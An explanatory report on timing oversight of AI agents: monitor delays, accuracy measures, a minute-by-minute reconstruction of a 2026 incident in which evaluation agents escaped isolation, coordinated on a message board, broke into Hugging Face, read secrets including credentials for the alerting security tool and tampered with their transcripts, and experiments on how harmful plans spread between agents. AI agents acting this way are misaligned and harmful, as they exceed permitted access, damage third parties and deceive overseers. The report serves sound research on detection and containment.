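# How Fast Oversight of AI Agents Must Act When Harm Spreads

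## What a monitor does, and the delays between a harm and its end

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, querying databases and sending messages. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent may take fifty steps to fix a billing error, each depending on the result of the last, and often nobody approves them along the way. The companion report on agents in the Singapore AI Safety Institute (AISI)'s *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities from an international group of scientists, describes an agent by four capabilities: perception, planning, memory and execution. Execution causes most of the trouble, because people get fewer chances to step in when a system acts by itself. Where several agents work together, one agent's error can also spread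 to the others and grow.

A monitor is a person, a program or another model that watches an agent and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report by researchers from universities, companies and civil society groups, describes automated monitors that track an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flag anomalies, and then either halt the agent or pass the matter to a human.

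A monitor mainly reads a log of what the agent does. An agent acts through tools, which are functions that a developer has connected to the model, such as searching the web or deleting a file. Each tool call can leave a record of the tool, the parameters and the output. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor may read that too. This reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it, but it is not a full record. Singapore AISI cites research by the AI company Anthropic in which the written reasoning did not always match the process that produced the answer.

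A monitor can catch only the failures that show up in the data it reads. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tested small, very cheap monitors that take microseconds per step and learn only from healthy runs. They read numerical traces of each step, such as how uncertain the model was about its own words. They caught only 28% of cases where an agent had quietly absorbed corrupted content. Adding a stream of data about the content itself raised the figure to 59%. The standard alternative is to have a second language model judge every step, which, according to the paper, costs more than running the agent.

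Monitors also differ in when they check actions. A synchronous monitor checks an action before it runs and can block it, but every check makes the agent wait. The documentation of Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents, gives a simple example in which the developer puts the tool "delete_file" on a list of blocked tools. The agent can still search, but any call to "delete_file" fails before it executes. The model receives the reason for the refusal and then tries something else. Such a list blocks only the tools on it, so the agent could still delete a file through another tool.

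An asynchronous monitor reviews actions after they have run, so the agent doesn't have to wait. The monitor can also read an hour of work at once, which helps because some harms show up only in a sequence of actions. OpenAI told a US government consultation, in a passage that Singapore AISI quote, that an incident may come from the order and combination of tool calls even when no single call is at fault. The drawback is that the action has already happened by the time the monitor flags it.

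### What the accuracy measures count

Three figures describe how well a monitor tells harmful runs from harmless ones. (A run is one agent's attempt at one task, from start to finish.) Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of harmful runs that the monitor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are harmful.

A monitor's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends on how common harm is. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of monitors for coding agents, reports a language-model judge with a sensitivity of 95.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.6%. In 1,000 runs of which 81 are harmful, the rate in the benchmark's larger test set, the judge would flag about 77 of the harmful runs and about 51 of the 919 harmless ones, so its precision would be roughly 60%. If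 only one run in 1,000 were harmful, the same judge would raise more than fifty false alarms for each correct flag.

Another measure is accuracy, the share of all runs that the monitor classifies correctly. All of these measures count each run as a single item, labeled either correctly or incorrectly, and none of them takes time into account.

### The chain from onset to containment

Onset is the moment of the first harmful or unauthorised action. Detection delay is the time from onset to the first alarm about the harm; an earlier alarm about an innocent command in the same run doesn't count. Decision delay is the time from that alarm to the decision to intervene, whether a person or a rule makes it. A person or an automated system then carries out the decision by revoking passwords, killing processes or cutting connections. Containment is the point from which the harm no longer reaches new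 agents, systems or people. Total delay is the time from onset to containment.

Suppose an agent starts copying customer records to an outside server at 14:00. The monitor next checks the logs at 14:50 and raises an alarm. The engineer on call reads the alarm at 15:20, spends ten minutes ruling out a scheduled backup, and at 15:30 decides to shut the agent down. The agent stops two minutes later, but it has already handed part of the job to a second agent, which keeps copying until 16:10. The total delay is 130 minutes: 50 for detection, 40 for decision and 40 for execution. If the monitor's vendor advertised only the time to alarm, that figure would leave out the last 80 minutes.

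Public health worked with a chain like this long before AI agents existed. *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks*, a 2004 report by Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, measures timeliness as the time from exposure to the start of an intervention. It lists ten milestones along the way, and the automated alert is the eighth. The earlier delays include waiting for symptoms to appear, for a patient to buy medicine or see a doctor, and for a clinic to send its records, which may happen once a week. A better detection algorithm shortens none of these. After the alert, someone still has to decide whether it deserves an investigation. For AI agents, it makes sense to keep measuring until containment, since the harm can continue long after the order to stop, as with the second agent above.

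Published timings for agents often cover only part of the time between a harm and its end. *AIR* (2026), which describes an incident-response system for agents, reports the time taken to check whether an incident has occurred, to contain it and recover, and to write a new rule against a repeat. This is more detail than most published timings give, but the check time starts when one of the system's rules fires. It therefore excludes any delay between the first harmful action and the rule firing.

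The delay before anyone notices a failure may be the longest. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examined silent failures, which produce no error message, in one agent system in daily use. Finding them took ten to a hundred times as long as repairing them, and some lasted for weeks. People found about 70% of them by reading the system's output and noticing that it looked odd. The sample leans towards slow cases because it excludes failures that the automatic tests caught, and a single system is weak evidence about agents in general. Still, well-resourced companies can have long detection delays too. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, and OpenAI's internal alert came three days after Hugging Face had made the break-in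 public.

### Two monitors with the same score

Suppose two monitors each catch 90 of 100 harmful runs and have the same false-positive rate. They are equally accurate on every measure, but the first raises its alarm 2 minutes after the harm starts and the second after 2 hours.

If the harm doubles every 30 minutes, it has grown by only about 5% when the first monitor's alarm sounds at two minutes, so the operator faces almost the same problem that existed at onset. The second monitor's alarm sounds at two hours, after four doublings, when the harm is 16 times its original size.

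An alarm contains nothing by itself, however. Say both operators need another hour to decide and act. The first then contains the harm after 62 minutes, at a little over 4 times its original size, and the second after three hours, at 64 times. The first is still about fifteen times better off, but most of the growth it suffers now comes from the hour after the alarm. Buying an even faster monitor would do it very little good. (Neither figure says anything about the ten harmful runs that each monitor missed. There the harm goes on growing until something else stops it.)

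Felicia and colleagues make the same argument in steps instead of minutes. They compare two detectors with 90% accuracy, one that flags the agent at step 4 of 20 and one that flags it at the last step, when the alarm is useful only to investigators. Both of these pairs are hypothetical, but researchers have measured differences in speed between models with similar accuracy. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) used 34 tasks in which a model reads the logs of a running application and looks for faults such as memory leaks. The original benchmark scored only accuracy. When the researchers fed in the logs in real time and timed the answers, models that could reason while new lines were still arriving were about as accurate as models that took turns reading and reasoning, and significantly faster. ("Asynchronous" in the title means reasoning while reading, not reviewing actions after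 the fact.) The result shows that accuracy scores alone can miss a difference in speed, but not how large that difference would be for agent monitors, because these models were watching software and not agents.

### Three kinds of harm

The doubling in the example was an assumption, and many harms don't double. How much damage a delay adds depends on how the harm grows, and it helps to distinguish three patterns of growth.

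Some harms are complete in one action. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a US startup that makes software for rental businesses, together with the backups, in a single call to its cloud provider. The whole sequence took nine seconds, according to the founder's account reported in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. No alarm after the call could have saved the data. Partnership on AI lists payments, overwritten records and sent messages as other actions of this type. To prevent such harms, a monitor has to check the action before it happens, and if it misses that moment, it makes no difference how late it is. Speed still matters for recovery, because customers are harmed for as long as an outage lasts. The one at PocketOS lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's incident database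 entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

Other harms accumulate at a steady rate, such as when an agent leaks records to an outside address or mines cryptocurrency on its owner's machines. The damage is roughly the rate multiplied by the total delay, so halving the delay halves the damage. An operator can estimate the cost of each minute of delay and compare it with the price of a faster monitor.

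The third pattern is spread from case to case. One agent picks up a bad instruction from a web page or a poisoned document and passes it to the agents it works with, which pass it on to others. Singapore AISI reports that Microsoft tested networks of agents at scale and identified such "agent worms" as one of the risks that arise only in networks. Another was attacks that travel through chains of agents without any of them detecting a problem. Once a bad instruction has spread, shutting down the first agent doesn't end the harm. The longer the delay, the more agents there are to find and stop, so a late alarm can also make the steps after it take longer.

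With invented rates, the amount of harm at containment looks like this:

| Pattern | Contained after 2 minutes | After 2 hours | After 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action (a deleted database) | the whole database | the whole database | the whole database |
| Steady (a leak of 1,000 records an hour) | 33 records | 2,000 records | 4,000 records |
| Spreading (one case, doubling every 30 minutes) | about 1 case | 16 cases | 256 cases |

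Going from two minutes to two hours multiplies the leak by 60 but the spreading harm by only about 15, so the leak can look more urgent over a short delay. The next two hours add another 2,000 records to the leak, the same as before, but they add 240 cases to the spreading harm, compared with 15 in the first two hours. Doubling eventually stops because few unaffected agents remain, but while it lasts, a delay that was tolerable for a slow spread can be ruinous for one twice as fast.

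How fast is "fast enough" depends on the harm. It may mean before the action, with an acceptable amount of harm per minute of delay, or within some number of doublings of the harm. Current benchmarks mostly rank monitors by how often they are right. Should they also rank them by how early they act relative to the speed of the harm? If so, how would anyone measure that speed, and how many false alarms would an earlier warning be worth?

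## Timing a real incident: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a good case for measuring delays because two detailed accounts of it appeared on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's technical report ends with a table of events, most of them timed to the minute. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* is by three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

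Reconstructing the delays requires putting every event on one clock, here UTC, and choosing which harm to time, since a long incident contains several harms that start at different times. The next step is to match each alarm to the harm it was about and find the decision that followed. The delays are the differences between these times. Where a source gives a date but no hour, the delay is given as a range.

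The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may have been impossible. Agents that got stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

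### The chronology

The behaviour behind the attack started at 17:06 on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note on an internal server asking other agents for a file it needed. The server stored software packages, but other agents found the note and left their own, and it became a message board. Agents reached the open internet through the server on 26 May. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access. By 20:15 on 26 June, agents had administrator rights on the server.

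On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a scan for machines on a network that will accept a connection. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

The agents kept going for another week. Their traffic overloaded the server, which failed late on 4 July. Responders investigating the outage on 5 July found an intruder with administrator rights on the server. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running by 01:16 on 6 July. The rebuild wiped the message board as a side effect. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

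Agents were on the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July. OpenAI dates the first entry on a new message board to 16:01 that day. Wijk and colleagues date the first message on the main board to about 23:00, roughly seven hours after the agent that wrote it had found it could create entries there. The two times are consistent if 16:01 marks the first entry and 23:00 the first one meant for other agents to read. Even with good logs, the board's start time differs by seven hours depending on which event counts as the start.

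The agents had another outside victim before Hugging Face. At 08:30 on 9 July they ran code inside an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was hosting there. At 09:41 on 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed in a public dataset and shared them on the board. At 04:38 on 11 July an agent obtained internal data from a Hugging Face production server for the first time, and within 26 minutes credentials from Hugging Face's systems were on the board too. The agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrative access across several of the company's clusters (groups of machines that run as one system).

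At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. By early that morning, all eleven agents that the outside researchers ranked as the attack's main coordinators had stopped. Wijk and colleagues don't know why the agents stopped, but suspect that an unrelated process killed the runs. The remaining agents carried on and were copying private source code shortly after midnight on 13 July. The intrusion ended that day, when Hugging Face cut off their access.

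Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about unusual activity around its internal package server at 12:03 on 19 July, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. On 20 July the responders found evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face, notified the company, and took the first containment measures. The clean-up took longer, partly because the agents had left working material behind.

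OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. About 1,200 of them used the main board between 8 and 13 July, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The attacker's log that Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes has more than 17,000 events. Agents also joined in quickly: of 533 already active on the board, over 90% soon took part. (The next section estimates how fast the board itself grew.)

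### The intervals

| Interval | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First note to first security alert | 12 May 17:06 | 27 June | 45 to 46 days |
| First alert to first disclosure at Hugging Face | 27 June | 11 July 04:38 | 13 to 14 days |
| Rebuilt server to new board | 6 July 01:16 | 8 July 16:01 | 2 days 15 hours |
| New board to first disclosure | 8 July 16:01 | 11 July 04:38 | 2 days 13 hours |
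| First disclosure to first command | 11 July 04:38 | 11 July 16:07 | 11 hours 29 minutes |
| First command to administrative access | 11 July 16:07 | 12 July, by about 05:00 | under 13 hours |
| First disclosure to end of intrusion | 11 July 04:38 | 13 July | 44 to 67 hours |
| First disclosure to OpenAI's alert | 11 July 04:38 | 19 July 12:03 | 8 days 7 hours |
| OpenAI's alert to first runs stopped | 19 July 12:03 | 19 July 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
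| First disclosure to containment at OpenAI | 11 July 04:38 | 20 July | 9 to 10 days |

The agents gained administrative access at Hugging Face about a day after the first data leak. OpenAI's alert came more than eight days after that leak and about six days after the intrusion had ended, so OpenAI's monitoring did not shorten the intrusion.

Eight days understates the detection delay, because the alert of 19 July was about activity in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI writes that this activity played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. None of its monitors ever raised an alarm about Hugging Face. Its responders made the connection a day after the alert, while investigating something else.

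Hugging Face's total delay was shorter, at two to three days. Its own detection system, which uses language models to sort security signals, flagged the compromise. The attack fell on a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day. That suggests a signal may have gone unanswered until Monday, though the company doesn't say so.

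Agents also did harm during the 5 hours and 34 minutes on 19 July. At 14:43, 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert, they used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, in OpenAI's cloud systems. Some of these were credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. By 15:59 agents controlled one of the underlying host machines. Responders would have prevented both if they had stopped every run involved within two hours of the alert. A monitor that always raised alarms promptly would have made no difference here, because the security tool had already raised the alert.

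### How far to trust the times

Every clock time in the table comes from OpenAI, which was reporting on its own failure. The Alabama attorney general had subpoenaed the company that same week, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its key findings. The outside researchers' times for the main events of 10 and 11 July agree with OpenAI's within a few minutes, although they worked from data OpenAI gave them.

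Their investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. It did not examine OpenAI's own detection and response, so OpenAI is the only source for what the on-call staff decided about the 27 June alert.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site, over three visits, with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. This was too much for anyone to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The agents made mistakes, and nobody noticed at first that one had left a large amount of data out of a draft figure. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports Cotra as saying that the researchers don't believe the model deceived them but cannot confirm this.

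The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The researchers reconstructed them and checked their method against exact times for 20 actions. They estimate they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Such errors matter little for an interval of eight days, but they could distort a growth rate measured over a few hours.

Agents also tampered with some of the records. At least 96 transcripts contain tool calls that did not run as recorded. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it saw affected the logs its monitors read, but this is hard to reconcile with the altered outputs in transcripts that OpenAI itself supplied. The cases the researchers found were small, obvious tests, so the chronology is probably still reliable. Such tampering is a bigger problem for a monitor that relies on the record of tool calls.

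### The decision of 27 June

The alert on 27 June was a true positive. It came less than 28 hours after agents had gained administrator rights on the package server, and two weeks before any harm to Hugging Face. The responders traced it to the right evaluation and found the message board, but staff let the run continue. This system would have passed a benchmark that scored only detection, and would have scored highly on one that rewarded early alarms.

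(The alert looks much worse against the first note of 12 May, which it trailed by more than six weeks. An early alarm for one harm can be a late one for another.)

OpenAI does not say why its staff decided as they did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the company's report contains essentially no reasoning from its employees. This is only a guess, but because ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, a port sweep from an ExploitGym run may have looked like a normal part of the test.

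Some evidence also suggests pressure to keep tests moving. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) relays a New York Times investigation, which reported that two employees had told executives that new models lacked proper monitoring during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to keep releases on schedule. Nothing published connects that exchange to the on-call decision, but it makes a reluctance to stop a run easier to understand.

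By 5 July, people at OpenAI had seen the message board at least twice, in late May and on 27 June, but the leaders responsible for the response on 5 and 6 July did not know that it existed or why it mattered. They dealt with a compromised server, and the tests resumed a day after the rebuild. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, count several missed chances going back to May. OpenAI largely concedes the point. Its technical report says that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that they "should have".

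Stopping the run on 27 June would probably not have been enough to protect Hugging Face. The attack came from runs that OpenAI launched on or after 7 July, and the main model involved had already been through weeks of training in which agents used message boards. The best evidence is from early July, when OpenAI rebuilt the server and revoked the agents' credentials, but agents were back on the internet within 47 hours. To prevent the attack, someone would have had to keep all such tests paused until OpenAI understood how the agents were communicating. An evaluator therefore has to check whether the harm stayed stopped, as well as time the decision. By that standard, the 6 July repair did not contain the harm.

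### Would a better monitor have caught it?

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current reasoning monitor would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

A replay of this kind can show that the evidence was there to find, which is useful because a monitor that failed on the recorded reasoning would surely have failed in July. The result is also plausible, because the agents wrote openly about the board and about cheating. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, even while they tried to falsify records of their actions.

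The replay can't show how the monitor would do on an incident that nobody has studied yet, because OpenAI used hindsight to improve the monitor's ability to find this type of behaviour. OpenAI also gives no count of false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flagged one run in 1,000, a batch of 30,000 agents would produce 30 false alarms, and a tired responder might dismiss a real alarm as another false one.

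"More than a day" is also imprecise. If the breach began with the disclosure at 04:38 on 11 July, the claim means only that the page came before 04:38 on 10 July. That could be as late as 36 hours after the new board appeared and 20 hours after agents had entered the application on Modal. If the breach began with the first command, the page could have come nearly 12 hours later still. OpenAI's reference to the "initial" activity suggests the page came earlier, but it has not published a time.

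A more convincing test would freeze the monitor, feed it the July logs in their original order, mixed with ordinary runs, and publish the time of the first alert and the number of false alerts. Even that test would not show whether staff would act on an alert. On 27 June they received one, with two weeks to spare, and let the run continue. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, but replaying the logs can't test whether they would do so.

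## Estimating how fast a harm spreads

A harm that passes from agent to agent is harder to forecast than one that accumulates at a constant rate, because it speeds up as more agents spread it. Epidemiologists and network scientists developed the standard models of spread long before AI agents existed. In 2026, several research groups applied these models to agents, with mixed results.

### Doubling time and R

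The simplest model assumes that every affected agent affects others at the same constant rate. The total then grows by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, which is what "exponential" means. A harm that starts with N cases and has a doubling time of D reaches N × 2^(t/D) cases after time t. Running the formula backwards gives the doubling time from two counts:

D = t / log₂(later count / earlier count)

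With 10 affected agents at noon and 80 at 13:30, the count has doubled three times in 90 minutes, so D is 30 minutes.

This calculation is easy to use because it needs no information about who affected whom. It is also easy to misuse, because it produces a doubling time from any two rising counts, even if the growth was linear or the agents never influenced each other.

A branching process describes the spread case by case. Each case causes R further cases on average, so the generations have expected sizes of 1, R, R², R³ and so on. If R is below 1, the generations shrink on average and the expected total, S, is finite. The first case causes R others on average, and each of those starts the same process again, so S = 1 + R × S, or S = 1/(1 − R). At an R of 0.5, an outbreak averages 2 cases, including the first. When R is close to 1, a small error in R changes the forecast a lot, because the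 average is 10 cases at an R of 0.9 and 100 at 0.99.

If R is above 1, the expected total number of cases keeps growing until too few agents are left to affect. A chain of cases can still die out early, because the first few may happen to cause no others. If each case causes 1.5 others on average, and the number varies only by chance (a Poisson distribution), a chain that starts from one case dies out by itself about 42% of the time.

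How fast a harm spreads depends on both R and the generation interval, the time between a case and the cases it causes. If that interval is always G, the doubling time is G × ln 2 / ln R. A harm with an R of 4 and an interval of an hour doubles every 30 minutes. One with an R of only 1.5 but an interval of 20 minutes spreads almost as fast, doubling every 34 minutes.

### Spread on a network

A branching process does not represent which agents can reach which others. The independent cascade model, which Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos used in 2003 to study influence in social networks, adds these links. A newly affected agent gets one chance to affect each unaffected agent it is linked to. Each attempt succeeds with a probability specific to that link, independently of the other attempts. The process stops when a round produces no new cases.

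In an example with five agents, A sends messages to B and C, B and C send messages to D, and D sends messages to E. The harm starts at A, and each link passes it on half the time.

B and C each have a 50% chance of catching it. D can catch it through B or through C. Each route needs two transmissions, so it works 25% of the time. Both routes fail 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of the time, which leaves D with a 43.75% chance. E's chance is half of D's, about 21.9%. The five probabilities, counting A as 1, add up to an expected 2.66 affected agents.

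The outcomes vary widely around that average. In 25% of runs the harm never leaves A, and in about 9% it reaches all five agents. Increasing every link's probability from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the expected total to 4.17. If the harm starts at E instead, the total is always 1, because E sends no messages to other agents. An estimate of R from a few cases can therefore depend heavily on which agents those cases were.

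### A model of agents going rogue

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, adapted these tools to agents. The team wanted to explain how agents that almost never misbehave alone could misbehave in the hundreds, as happened at Hugging Face. They distinguish starting a bad plan from joining one.

Their unit is a session, meaning one agent's run together with everything in its working context. A session can be in one of four states:

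- **Clean:** it has received nothing harmful.
- **Exposed:** it has received part of a harmful plan but has not acted on it.
- **Rogue:** it proposes or carries out forbidden actions, and can pass the plan on.
- **Recovered:** it has returned to safe behaviour, or someone has shut it down or isolated it.

The harm spreads as text in the context and doesn't change the model's weights. A reset can therefore make a session clean again, but it doesn't give the session lasting immunity.

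A clean session occasionally goes rogue by itself. The chance per decision may be tiny, but large deployments make many decisions. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the probability of at least one rogue session in 100,000 independent decisions is about 63%.

How a harm spreads depends on R, the number of handoffs a rogue session makes before it recovers, multiplied by the chance that a recipient adopts the plan. A rogue session that hands off work six times an hour and lasts 30 minutes makes three handoffs. If one recipient in five adopts the plan, R is 0.6. Stopping rogue sessions in half the time would halve the number of handoffs, and therefore R. Faster oversight can thus change whether a harm spreads at all, as well as how far it spreads before someone stops it.

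Many systems mix models, and then one adoption rate isn't enough. Wu and colleagues use a matrix that lists how many cases a rogue session of each model causes among sessions of every model. Here is an invented example with a gullible model that adopts 60% of the plans it receives and a careful one that adopts 10%:

| New cases among | From one rogue gullible session | From one rogue careful session |
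|---|---|---|
| Gullible sessions | 2 handoffs × 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.5 handoffs × 0.6 = 0.3 |
| Careful sessions | 2 handoffs × 0.1 = 0.2 | 1 handoff × 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Total | 1.4 | 0.4 |

The harm spreads even though the average of the two totals is 0.9, which is below 1. After a few generations most of the rogue sessions are gullible ones, and each generation is about 1.25 times the size of the one before. That factor is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, and it takes the place of R. A test that started with a careful session and counted only the new cases from its own handoffs would find 0.4 and would not detect the growth.

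### Testing whether agents adopt a bad plan

The same team built a test called RogueHandoff-20 to measure adoption. Its 20 scenarios cover tasks such as incident response, refunds and software releases. In each one, the agent has two tools for inspecting the situation, a third that takes the forbidden action and a fourth that resolves the matter safely. A version of Qwen-27B with weakened refusals produced the bad histories, in which it read the task, inspected the evidence and issued a harmful tool call that had not yet run. The researchers gave the tested agent each history as its own past and told it only to "Continue". A log outside the agent's control recorded what it did next.

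They compared this with a normal task and with a direct request for the same harmful act. These are the shares of scenarios in which each of four model routes (a route is a model as one provider serves it) carried out the harm:

| Model route | Normal task | Direct request | Inserted history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| glm-5.3-flash-ioa | 0% | 10% | 40% |
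| glm-5.3-ioa | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Harm occurred in 0 to 5% of normal tasks and in 40 to 95% of tasks with an inserted history. A model's refusal of a direct request was a poor predictor of whether it would resist an inherited plan. The model deepseek-v4-flash did more than twice as much harm when the plan looked like work already under way.

The rate of harm also depended on how much of the history the agent received, but it did not rise steadily with length. deepseek-v4-flash did no harm when the histories were cut to roughly a quarter, half or three quarters of their length, but did harm 85% of the time with the full history. Among the 60 cut histories given to glm-5.3-flash-ioa, all six harmful outcomes came from the 22 that happened to end on a complete tool call. A finished command ready to run seems far more persuasive than pages of unfinished reasoning, so an adoption rate for "a bad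 message" in general may not mean much.

RogueHandoff-20 measured only adoption, since no agent passed anything to a further agent. At the lowest adoption rate, 40%, R would exceed 1 if a rogue session made more than about 2.5 handoffs, and at 95% just over one would be enough. This assumes that every agent that adopts a plan also passes it on, which the test didn't check. The test also presented the plan as the agent's own earlier work, which is probably more convincing than a stranger's message. Each scenario ran only once per condition, so even a result of 0 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate as high as 13.9%.

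The team separately examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents to see whether agents meant to work alone can reach each other. In one set-up, the default settings put separate containers (isolated environments for running software) on a shared network, and a program in one container could read fresh data from another. In a second, each run had its own network and the same attempt failed. These tests show only whether contact is possible. A link counts towards R when an agent actually reads what another has written, and nobody has measured how often that happens.

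### More links, more spread?

If R is contacts times adoption, cutting links between agents should slow the spread. But those links are often useful, such as for checking each other's answers. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, worked out when a network can have enough links for accuracy while R stays below 1.

In one illustration, 32 agents each have a 65% chance of being right alone, and the designer wants a majority vote among neighbours to be right 90% of the time. That takes at least 16 links per agent. An agent that believes a false claim passes it over each link 0.12 times on average before someone corrects it. If a third of recipients adopt the claim, 16 links give an R (the average number of agents each believer convinces) of 0.12 × 16 / 3 = 0.64, and R stays below 1 up to 24 links. If two thirds adopt it, R is already 1.28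 at 16 links, so the error grows in any network with enough links to meet the designer's 90% target.

The result reverses if each agent has a fixed amount of communication to divide among its contacts. Adding recipients then weakens each link in proportion, so the number of links has no effect on R. A shared message board is much closer to the case with a fixed amount per link, because posting to a thousand readers takes no more effort than posting to ten.

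The simulations also show that the threshold is not sharp in a small group. With 32 agents, an error reached seven or more of them in only about 20% of runs when R was 1.2, and still did so in almost 5% of runs when R was 0.64.

Niu and colleagues then tested the idea on six copies of the model grok-4.3, one of which started with a false claim. The first agent convinced an average of 0.667 others when it had two neighbours, 1.333 when it had four, and 1.667 when it had five. On average, a third of the exposed neighbours adopted the claim in each case, so all of the increase came from having more contacts. However, the researchers had told each agent how reliable its own source and the false report were, and the model followed the one with the higher number in all 420 decisions. Two of the six agents had a source rated less reliable than the false report, so the design fixed the adoption rate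 at one third. The experiment therefore confirms the arithmetic in a system designed to follow it, but provides little evidence of how readily agents accept false claims in real work.

### Spread over several steps

Measurements of complete chains are rarer. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports the most detailed ones so far, from simulated groups of 30 personal assistants. The assistants had no direct contact and only read and wrote documents their users shared. The researchers planted a harmful instruction in three of those documents. They tested each of four models in three such groups.

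Agents affected in the first 15 time steps went on to affect between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average, depending on the model. Those affected in steps 16 to 30 went on to affect between 0.4 and 0.9, largely because fewer unaffected agents remained. This decline happens in any closed group, since an agent that would affect two others when none of its contacts have the harm will affect only about one when half of them already have it. By the end, the instruction had reached 60 to 80% of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna and 90 to 100% of those running GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The longest chain of transmission had eight links.

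Growth was roughly linear even with an early R above 1, with about one more agent affected every two steps for most of the models. In a group of 30 that starts with three planted documents, the spread can double little more than three times, so exponential growth had hardly any time to show. The pace depended mainly on how often agents came across an affected document, since most agents that read one adopted the instruction.

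The most prolific 20% of affected agents caused 69% of the spread, while 53% affected no other agents. An early estimate of R therefore depends heavily on whether the sample includes one of the prolific agents. Each early value here comes from only 19 to 30 agents, and the highest, 2.1 for Kimi-K2.6, is largely due to one agent that affected 19 others. A count that stops rising doesn't mean the harm is over, because some chains paused and then resumed. One paused for 23 steps before affecting five more agents, because its documents were still in circulation.

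The researchers had tuned the instruction for each model, using about 4,000 trial jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna alone, so these figures show what a determined attacker might achieve. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) also bred ideas to spread, but found much more resistance. They placed one "infected" agent in a team of six working on a coding project. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones such as devotion to whales. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were immune to an idea about AI supremacy that took hold in three other models. When the first agent could talk to only one teammate, who then had to convince the rest, the idea usually failed at that second step. A brief warning in the agents' instructions made them almost completely immune.

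Both results can be right, because R depends on the model, the message, the channel and the instructions. It can be well above 1 in one system and close to 0 in another. An operator therefore has to measure R in the system that needs protecting rather than use a value from a published experiment.

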